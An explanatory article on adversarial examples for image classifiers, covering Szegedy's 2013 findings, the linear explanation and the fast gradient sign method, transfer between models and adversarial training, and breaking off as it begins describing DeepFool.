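# Universal adversarial perturbations and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

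## Classifiers, small perturbations and the 2013 discovery

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and adds a pattern, called a perturbation, that is too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. In 2013, in the first work on adversarial examples for deep neural networks, researchers computed a separate perturbation for each image. Others later found universal perturbations, single fixed patterns that change a classifier's label on most images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers have disputed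 this linear explanation since at least 2016.

### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector with 784 entries, one brightness per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three entries per pixel, so a 221-by-221 colour photograph has 146,523. The network turns this vector into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. It is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the label and very large when it puts almost none there.

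Training and attack use the same loss but hold different things fixed, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues point out in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018). In training, an optimiser keeps the images fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. This input gradient has one entry per pixel, and backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradient in training, can compute it just as easily.

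For a small network one can write such a gradient out by hand. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, did so for a network with a single output g and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. Each hidden unit contributes to the gradient the product of the two weights on its path, scaled by the slope of the sigmoid at the unit's current value. These slopes vary from image to image, so the gradient does too. A linear function w·x + b has no sigmoid, so its gradient is w for every image.

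### Size, boundaries and targets

An attacker's budget is a limit on the size of the perturbation, and size can be measured in different ways. Suppose a four-pixel image has two possible perturbations, p = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and q = (0.2, 0, 0, 0). The max norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.1 for p and 0.2 for q. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.2 for both. A max-norm budget of 0.1 therefore allows p but not q, while a 2-norm budget of 0.2 allows both. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a 2-norm of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

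Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, computes the cat logit minus the dog logit as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + 0.2. For the image x this difference is −0.2, so the label is dog. Adding p raises the difference by 0.4, to 0.2, and the label becomes cat. Adding q raises it by 0.2, to zero, which puts the image on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. The two perturbations have the same length, but p has a larger effect because it changes every pixel in the direction that raises the difference.

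When a classifier has more than two classes, an attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker can push the input across the nearest decision boundary. A targeted attack must produce one chosen class, whose region may be farther away. Carlini and Wagner note that one can always carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

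### Networks made of linear pieces

Real networks are not linear like the cat-and-dog classifier, but many consist of linear pieces. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is a continuous function with finitely many pieces, each of which is linear up to an added constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units. Where y > x > 0, the first two units of each layer are active and the third outputs zero. Because this pattern is fixed throughout the region, the layers combine into a single linear function, and the output is −x. If the input crosses the line y = x with both values still positive, one unit in the second layer switches off and the output becomes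 −y. The function is continuous at the line, where −x and −y are equal, but its gradient changes abruptly from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

Piecewise linearity alone settles little about adversarial examples, because its consequences depend on how large the linear pieces are relative to the perturbation. The gradients of the logits predict a perturbation's effect on the logits exactly if it stays inside one piece, but the prediction can be badly wrong if it crosses many. A network can have very many pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) builds on a result that deep networks can divide their input space into exponentially more pieces than shallow networks with the same number of units. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's pieces exactly is intractable in general, under standard assumptions, even with a single hidden layer.

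### The search for the smallest change

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to work on spam filters between 2004 and 2006, when researchers got junk mail past linear filters by disguising the words with the largest weights or adding words typical of honest mail. Some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold out better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of them, and they credited the nonlinearity. But they had in effect designed the attack for linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient instead and evaded nonlinear classifiers too, neural networks among them. (Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, as both worked on that attack.)

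Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks pick out in an image. They looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected changes to the background or the object's shape and was surprised to find that the changes were almost invisible. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences.

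Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r with the smallest 2-norm such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum of two terms instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second moves the image towards the target label. They minimised this objective with box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate a function's curvature and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. "Box-constrained" refers to the limits on the pixel values.

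The result depends on the constant c, which balances the size of r against the loss. Too much weight on size shrinks r to nothing and leaves the label unchanged, while too little makes the search return a larger change than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues ask for the minimum c that works, which makes sense only if c multiplies the loss rather than the size. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) sets the problem up that way. Its search starts with a tiny weight on the loss, doubles it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the weights that fail and those that succeed. With a convex loss, Szegedy and colleagues' method would find the closest adversarial example. Networks do not have convex losses, so a success proves only that an adversarial example exists at the distance found, and a closer one may exist. The method is also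 slow because each image requires a series of optimisations.

### What the experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on three kinds of network. AlexNet had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. QuocNet had about a billion parameters and had been trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube. The others were small classifiers for MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried.

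They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the 2-norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For AlexNet, the average over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The MNIST models required larger changes. Reducing accuracy on the training images to zero took an average distortion of 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, and 0.062 for a linear softmax classifier with no hidden layer. Changes of that size are visible on a digit, but it remains perfectly readable. Random noise was much less effective. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

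Transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also causes errors in another, was more surprising. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Gaussian noise of a larger size, 0.1, caused no errors in either. The two sigmoid networks misclassified 48.1% and 47% of the examples made for a heavily regularised linear classifier, though these examples had more than twice the distortion. Such error rates need to be compared with each model's error on unaltered images. The same linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so its errors on those examples are not evidence of transfer.

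In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves so that not all the networks shared training data. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then perturbed the test images for each network in turn and fed the perturbed images to all three. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

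| Test images perturbed for | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| none (Gaussian noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| none (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

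At the smallest distortion, perturbations made for a network trained on one half of the data produce an error rate of only 5% to 8% on a network trained on the other half, compared with 2% to 3% for noise. This is weak evidence against transfer, because a minimal perturbation moves an image only just across the first network's boundary, and a slightly different boundary can leave it on the correct side. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate between halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. So the direction of a perturbation carries over to a network trained on different images of digits, even when its original length is too small to cause an error there.

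### Rare but dense

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained how a network that labels new images well can still fail on near-copies of them. They suggested that adversarial inputs occupy low-probability "pockets", so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies close to virtually every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers, which labels every irrational number correctly and mislabels every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number it labels correctly.

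No ordinary network can be like that in the strict sense. Its logits are continuous, so an image whose top logit is clearly ahead has some neighbourhood, however small, in which the label cannot change. A looser picture, of very many small pockets, is still possible. Tabacof and Valle tested it by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the wrong label survived. They used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 noisy copies at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to leave a pocket completely, so the pockets are not isolated points, although the regions around the original images were much more stable. Later evidence better supports the idea that the pockets are numerous, though not that they are small. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that send more than 100 images each to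 its own arbitrarily chosen class, and uses a self-described toy theory to estimate from this that there are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ distinct class regions around every image.

None of this explains how pockets would form. Szegedy and colleagues describe a network's output as "a highly nonlinear function of its input", but they do not name nonlinearity as the cause. Tanay and Griffin read the paper as suggesting this, and Goodfellow and colleagues mention extreme nonlinearity as a speculative explanation current by 2014. A function that bends sharply and often can change its label over a short distance, but that does not explain why training would produce a rule as odd as the one about rational numbers. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 results, in which linear classifiers, which have no bends, failed too.

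The closest thing to a mechanism in the paper is a set of upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and for all eight layers they multiply to roughly 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation steps between them. A tiny change at the input could therefore become a large one at the output. Szegedy and colleagues caution that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds would rule them out.

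Transfer is a bigger problem for this explanation. If the pockets came from each network's excess flexibility, there would be no reason to expect them in the same places in two networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection and added that models that fail on the same adversarial example often agree on the wrong class. Networks B and C shared no training images, yet the enlarged perturbations made for C fooled B half the time. Szegedy and colleagues conceded that their calculation was not meant to explain transfer.

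## The linear explanation of 2014 and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues started from linear classifiers, whose failures the pockets explanation could not account for. They argued that an attacker can change a linear function's output greatly by changing many inputs slightly, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear functions.

### Small changes that add up

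An ordinary digital image stores each brightness value in 8 bits, which gives 256 steps and discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to such small differences, so it should give an image x and a perturbed image x + η the same label whenever every entry of η is smaller in magnitude than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues show why a linear classifier may give them different labels.

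Such a classifier scores an image by its dot product with a weight vector w. Adding η to the image gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The second term does not depend on the image, so the attacker only has to make w·η as large as the budget permits. Under a max-norm budget ε, each pixel can move up or down by ε regardless of what the others do, and pixel i contributes wᵢηᵢ to the score. That contribution is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

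η = ε·sign(w)

and it raises the score by the sum of ε|wᵢ| over all pixels. With n pixel values and a mean weight size of m, the sum is εmn. (Goodfellow and colleagues print sign(w) without the ε at this step, and Tanay and Griffin restore it when they restate the argument.) The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

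A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. If every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is a single brightness step, ε = 1/255, the aligned perturbation raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that is enough to raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%.

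If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change and the size stays the same, each pixel adds or subtracts εm with equal chance, and most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of εm√n, about 0.015, which is √n ≈ 388 times smaller than 5.9. The two perturbations have the same max norm and the same 2-norm and differ only in their signs. This fits the 2013 finding that Gaussian noise did almost nothing at sizes where a computed perturbation caused many errors.

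Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, does the same calculation with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. The initial score is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.5 ten times, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. With only ten inputs, each change has to be fairly large compared with the inputs themselves, which range from −4 to 5. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by about 0.00003 would raise the score by the same amount.

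Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. The classifier responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

The argument depends on m as much as on n, and the weight of 0.01 in the example is arbitrary. With weights of 0.001, the score would move by only 0.59. Karpathy trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and found that stronger regularization, which keeps weights small, made it harder to fool. But the smooth-weighted version he shows classified only 1.6% of new images correctly, compared with 3.0% for his best model. Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score w·x can also grow with n, so a large number of pixels does not by itself make a perturbation powerful.

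### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but it does have an input gradient at every image, and Goodfellow and colleagues put this in the place of w. Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with true label y, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·η

The right-hand side is linear in η, so the earlier argument applies unchanged. Within a max-norm budget, the perturbation that raises this approximate loss the most is

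η = ε·sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker runs the network once to compute the loss and backpropagation once to compute g, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. Attackers usually then clip the result to keep each pixel within its permitted range, a step *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes in its description. The method uses the sign because of the choice of norm. Under a 2-norm budget, the best step would follow g itself, scaled to the permitted length, because changing influential pixels more than others would then raise the loss more than changing every pixel equally.

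FGSM takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, which may or may not change the label. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the label.

For logistic regression the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Since ζ is increasing, the attacker maximizes the loss by making y(w·x + b) as low as possible. The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −y·w, so its sign is −y·sign(w), and this is the direction that lowers y(w·x + b) the most within the budget. The loss is a curved function of the image, but the curvature affects only how much the loss rises, not which perturbation raises it most.

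With more than two classes, the fast gradient sign method is no longer exact, even for a linear model. The gradient of the softmax loss is Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − w_y, where wⱼ is the weight vector of class j and pⱼ is the probability the model gives it. Perturbing the image changes these probabilities, which changes the direction of the gradient. A deep network adds another source of error, because the perturbed image may lie in a different linear region of the network from the original.

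Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are linear enough for one step to produce an adversarial example, and they pointed to how engineers build them. ReLUs and maxout units are piecewise linear; a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. Sigmoid units are curved, but engineers tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the middle of their range, where the curve is nearly straight. They make these choices because near-linear networks are easier to train. If the linear explanation is right, the same choices also make networks less resistant to adversarial examples.

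### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation is the sign pattern of the weights, and a person would not readily guess that it relates to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

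With the same budget on all ten MNIST digits, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deep maxout network misclassified fewer, 89.4%, but with a higher average confidence of 97.6%.

A perturbation of 0.25 per pixel is perceptible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes well short of turning one into the other, and people can easily read the altered digits. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a 2-norm of 7. The slides for Goodfellow's Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), show a perturbation with a 2-norm of only 3.96 that changes an example's true class. A max-norm limit of 0.25 excludes such edits, because redrawing a stroke requires large changes to a few pixels. A single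 gradient step finds errors with little computation, but it needs about four times the distortion of the 2013 perturbations.

The other two tests used photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This ε is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values after preprocessing. In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

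That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his coauthors altered the 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture they published. The panda example therefore illustrates the precision argument well, since the network responded to a difference that an ordinary image file does not record. For the same reason, the example does not show that someone could carry out this attack by uploading an image file. It also uses only one photograph, and Goodfellow and colleagues give no error rate for ImageNet.

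The fast gradient sign method is crude, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" counts its success as evidence for the linear explanation. The evidence is real but indirect, because a single step can also succeed on a strongly curved function if the loss happens to be higher where the step ends.

### Scores along a straight line

For more direct evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single MNIST image of a 4 forward and backward along its FGSM direction, recording all ten logits of a maxout network at each value of ε. The ten curves consist of visibly straight segments, whereas a network that was highly nonlinear along this path would produce curves that twist and cross repeatedly. The network labels the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original. Beyond that band, it assigns wrong labels that persist over long stretches, and the logits become increasingly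 extreme.

This is strong evidence against the pockets explanation, because adversarial examples fill whole intervals along this line. The plot is weaker evidence that the network is linear at the scale of an attack. Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, its logits must eventually become exactly linear along any straight line, whatever happens near the image. Goodfellow later published a similar plot for a photograph of a car, scaling the perturbation by factors from −10 to 10, and again remarked on linearity "far from the data". The linear explanation depends on the network's behavior in the short stretch within the budget, and a plot for one image is little evidence of how typical that behavior is.

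### Why different models make the same mistakes

In the linear view, an adversarial perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and a large enough ε. Many directions meet the first condition, so a perturbation computed for one model has a fair chance of working on another.

This takes little similarity, as the 224-by-224 image shows. Suppose a second linear model also has weights of size 0.01, but their signs agree with the first model's on only 60% of the pixels. The first model's best perturbation then raises the second model's score on 60% of the pixels and lowers it on 40%. The net change is 20% of 5.9, or about 1.2, which is much less than the change in the first model's score but still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random signs.

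This leaves open why models that share a mistake also tend to agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that all networks trained by current methods resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data because learning algorithms generalize. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. The two models have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

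Goodfellow and colleagues tested the hypothesis by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network scores a class by how close the input lies to a stored template, so it is far from linear. If maxout networks resemble linear classifiers, the softmax model should repeat the maxout network's mistakes more often than the RBF network does.

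It did. Among the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax model chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap reflects how often each model errs at all. The fairer comparison counts only examples on which both models in a pair made a mistake, and there softmax agreed with maxout in 84.6% of cases and the RBF network in 54.3%. (Dividing the first pair of figures by the second implies that the softmax model misclassified about 65% of the examples that had fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network about 29%.)

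The margin of 30 points supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high for a model meant to be the nonlinear contrast. Random picks among the nine wrong digits would have agreed with maxout about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component, and note that it agrees with softmax about as often, at 53.6%. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike. Any classifier, linear or not, may tend to misclassify a 4 as a 9, and the experiment has no baseline for ordinary confusions of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

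The hypothesis is also harder to believe for ImageNet than for MNIST. A linear classifier does fairly well on handwritten digits, so a good network could plausibly resemble one. Karpathy's best linear classifier for ImageNet was right 3.0% of the time, so an accurate network's labels cannot match its labels very closely. Models also agree on the wrong class much less often on ImageNet, at least when the attacker chooses the class. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes the rate at which targeted examples carry their class over to another model as "abysmally lower" than the rate at which they cause any error. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports the first large proportion of targeted examples that kept their target labels when transferred, which required computing each example against several models at once. In 2023, *A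 Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* still listed targeted transfer as much the harder problem, and noted that both targeted and untargeted transfer vary considerably between architectures.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes that the direction models share may be the difference between the average inputs of two classes. A model that separates the classes well will often respond strongly to that direction, and a perturbation along it then affects many models. But the paper also constructs a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both are vulnerable. Transfer therefore depends on whether the data lead both models to rely on the same directions.

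### Controls

By 2014 there were several other hypotheses, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested some of them with FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.25. The results are below, alongside those for the ordinary models.

| Model | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with ±0.25 added at random to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
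| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ±0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, attack on all twelve | 91.1% | not given |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, attack on one | 87.9% | not given |
| MP-DBM (generative model) | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout, trained on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training with noise made almost no difference, as expected from the linear argument. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it often does not make the training image harder to classify. Even a large set of noisy training images may contain almost none that resemble adversarial examples.

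The ensemble experiment tested whether the vulnerability comes from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. The twelve networks were trained with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. An attack on just one network still raised the ensemble's error to 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for an attack on all twelve. The vulnerability of maxout networks on MNIST therefore does not depend on the random seed of a particular training run.

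The MP-DBM, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, models the distribution of the images as well as their labels. Some researchers had hoped that such a model would recognise an unnatural input and classify it with low confidence. Its error on clean images was 0.88%, but under attack it did worse than the maxout network. Goodfellow's 2016 slides give a possible reason, which is that two models can assign nearly the same likelihood to every image and still classify the images differently, and training for likelihood does little to favour one model over the other. His slide of failed defences also listed dropout, error-correcting codes and a second network to remove the perturbation.

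The RBF network is the most important control for the linear explanation because it changes the supposed cause, linearity. An RBF unit gives a high probability only near its template, while a linear unit's score keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of its weights. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. On pure Gaussian noise, it never gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network gave a digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the noise images, and the linear softmax classifier did so for 59.8%.

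Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks naturally immune in the sense that they have low confidence when they are wrong, which is a narrower kind of immunity than getting the label right. The drawback is that RBF units tolerate little variation in their inputs, so they do not generalize well. When the researchers tried to build deeper models with enough quadratic behaviour to resist perturbations, every model had a high error on its training set. This is consistent with the trade-off they hypothesize between ease of training and robustness, but failing to train a few architectures in 2014 does not prove that the trade-off is inescapable.

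### Training on FGSM examples

If linearity is the problem, a deep network has one advantage over a linear classifier. A linear function cannot stay flat around each training image and still give different labels to different images. A network with a sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate such a function, but ordinary training does not ask for it. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow for extensive use. FGSM made the examples cheap enough to compute afresh at every step, against the network's current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the two losses:

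½·J(x, y) + ½·J(x + ε·sign(g), y)

They first worked out what this sort of training does to logistic regression, taking only the adversarial part of the loss. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this model, so the worst-case loss has a closed form, ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (Goodfellow and colleagues print y outside the whole bracket, which is right only for y = 1.) This resembles L1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here ‖w‖₁ is inside ζ, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, while an ordinary L1 penalty remains. The difference mattered in practice on MNIST, where adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%.

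Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network already used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial images to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged an error of 0.782%, the best result reported until then for models that ignore the spatial arrangement of the pixels, though statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

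Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its confidence was still 81.4% on average.

The 17.9% figure applies only to the attack that the network had trained on, and later work gives reason to distrust such figures. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that ImageNet models trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, with accuracies of 86% to 89% against 76.6%. This effect, called label leaking, arises because an attacker computes the FGSM perturbation from the true label, so the model can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared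 when the models were trained and tested with a one-step method that does not use the true label.

Other researchers found a more serious failure, called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, can drop to zero within a few epochs of one-step adversarial training, even as accuracy against FGSM climbs. The problem persists with modern networks. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM ended with almost no robustness to such a multi-step attack. In a control run for *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training collapsed on only one of three random seeds. Adding random noise before the FGSM step can prevent the collapse, as *SORA* recounts.

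These failures matter for the linear explanation as well as for the defence. If the loss were close to linear within the budget, the FGSM perturbation would be close to the worst possible one, and a network that resisted it would resist the others too. Mądry and colleagues discourage using FGSM for attack or defence because the gradient at an image may not predict the loss a short distance away. Still, a network trained against FGSM is a special case, because it can lower its training loss by making that gradient misleading, so its curvature is little evidence of how linear an ordinary network is.

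### From one image to another

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded from the linear view that adversarial perturbations "generalize across different clean examples", because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point in space where it ends. A perturbation made for one photograph should therefore also cause errors when an attacker adds it to another.

For logistic regression, the best perturbation is −y·ε·sign(w), which depends on the label y but not on the image. Every 3 in the MNIST experiment therefore received the same perturbation and every 7 received its negative. These two perturbations raised the error rate to 99%.

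A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so the conclusion does not follow for deep networks. To a first approximation, a perturbation made for an image x changes the loss on another image x′ by ε·sign(g(x))·g(x′). This change is large if the two gradients have matching signs on clearly more than half of the pixels, and near zero if they are unrelated. How far a trained network's gradients agree across images has to be measured, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not report such a measurement. In their deep-network experiments they computed a new perturbation for each image, and their transfer tests tried perturbed images on other models but did not apply one image's perturbation to another image.

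*Lecture 16*, a student's notes on a talk by Goodfellow, records a stronger claim, that adding the offset from one adversarial example to any other clean image always produces another adversarial example. The notes give no figures for this. Researchers began testing the idea systematically in 2016, when they searched for a single perturbation that would change a deep network's label on most images.

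## Repeated small steps: iterative attacks on single images, 2015–2018

Searches for universal perturbations build on iterative attacks first developed for single images. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so its single step may end in the wrong place if the gradient changes along the way. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so each linear approximation has to hold for only one step.

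### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the perturbation with the smallest 2-norm that changes an image's label to any other label. For a linear classifier with two classes, they could write down the exact answer. Such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks the class by the sign of f(x). The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is flat, and w is perpendicular to it. The shortest path to the boundary therefore runs along w, and the perturbation that just reaches it is

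r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the 2-norm of w. Suppose f(x) = 1.2 and w = (3, 4). Then ‖w‖² = 25 and r = −1.2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.144, −0.192). Adding r changes f by 3 × (−0.144) + 4 × (−0.192) = −1.2, which brings it to zero. The length of r is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24, and no shorter perturbation reaches the boundary.

The boundary of a deep network is generally not flat, so DeepFool uses the gradient of f at the current image xᵢ in place of w, and repeats:

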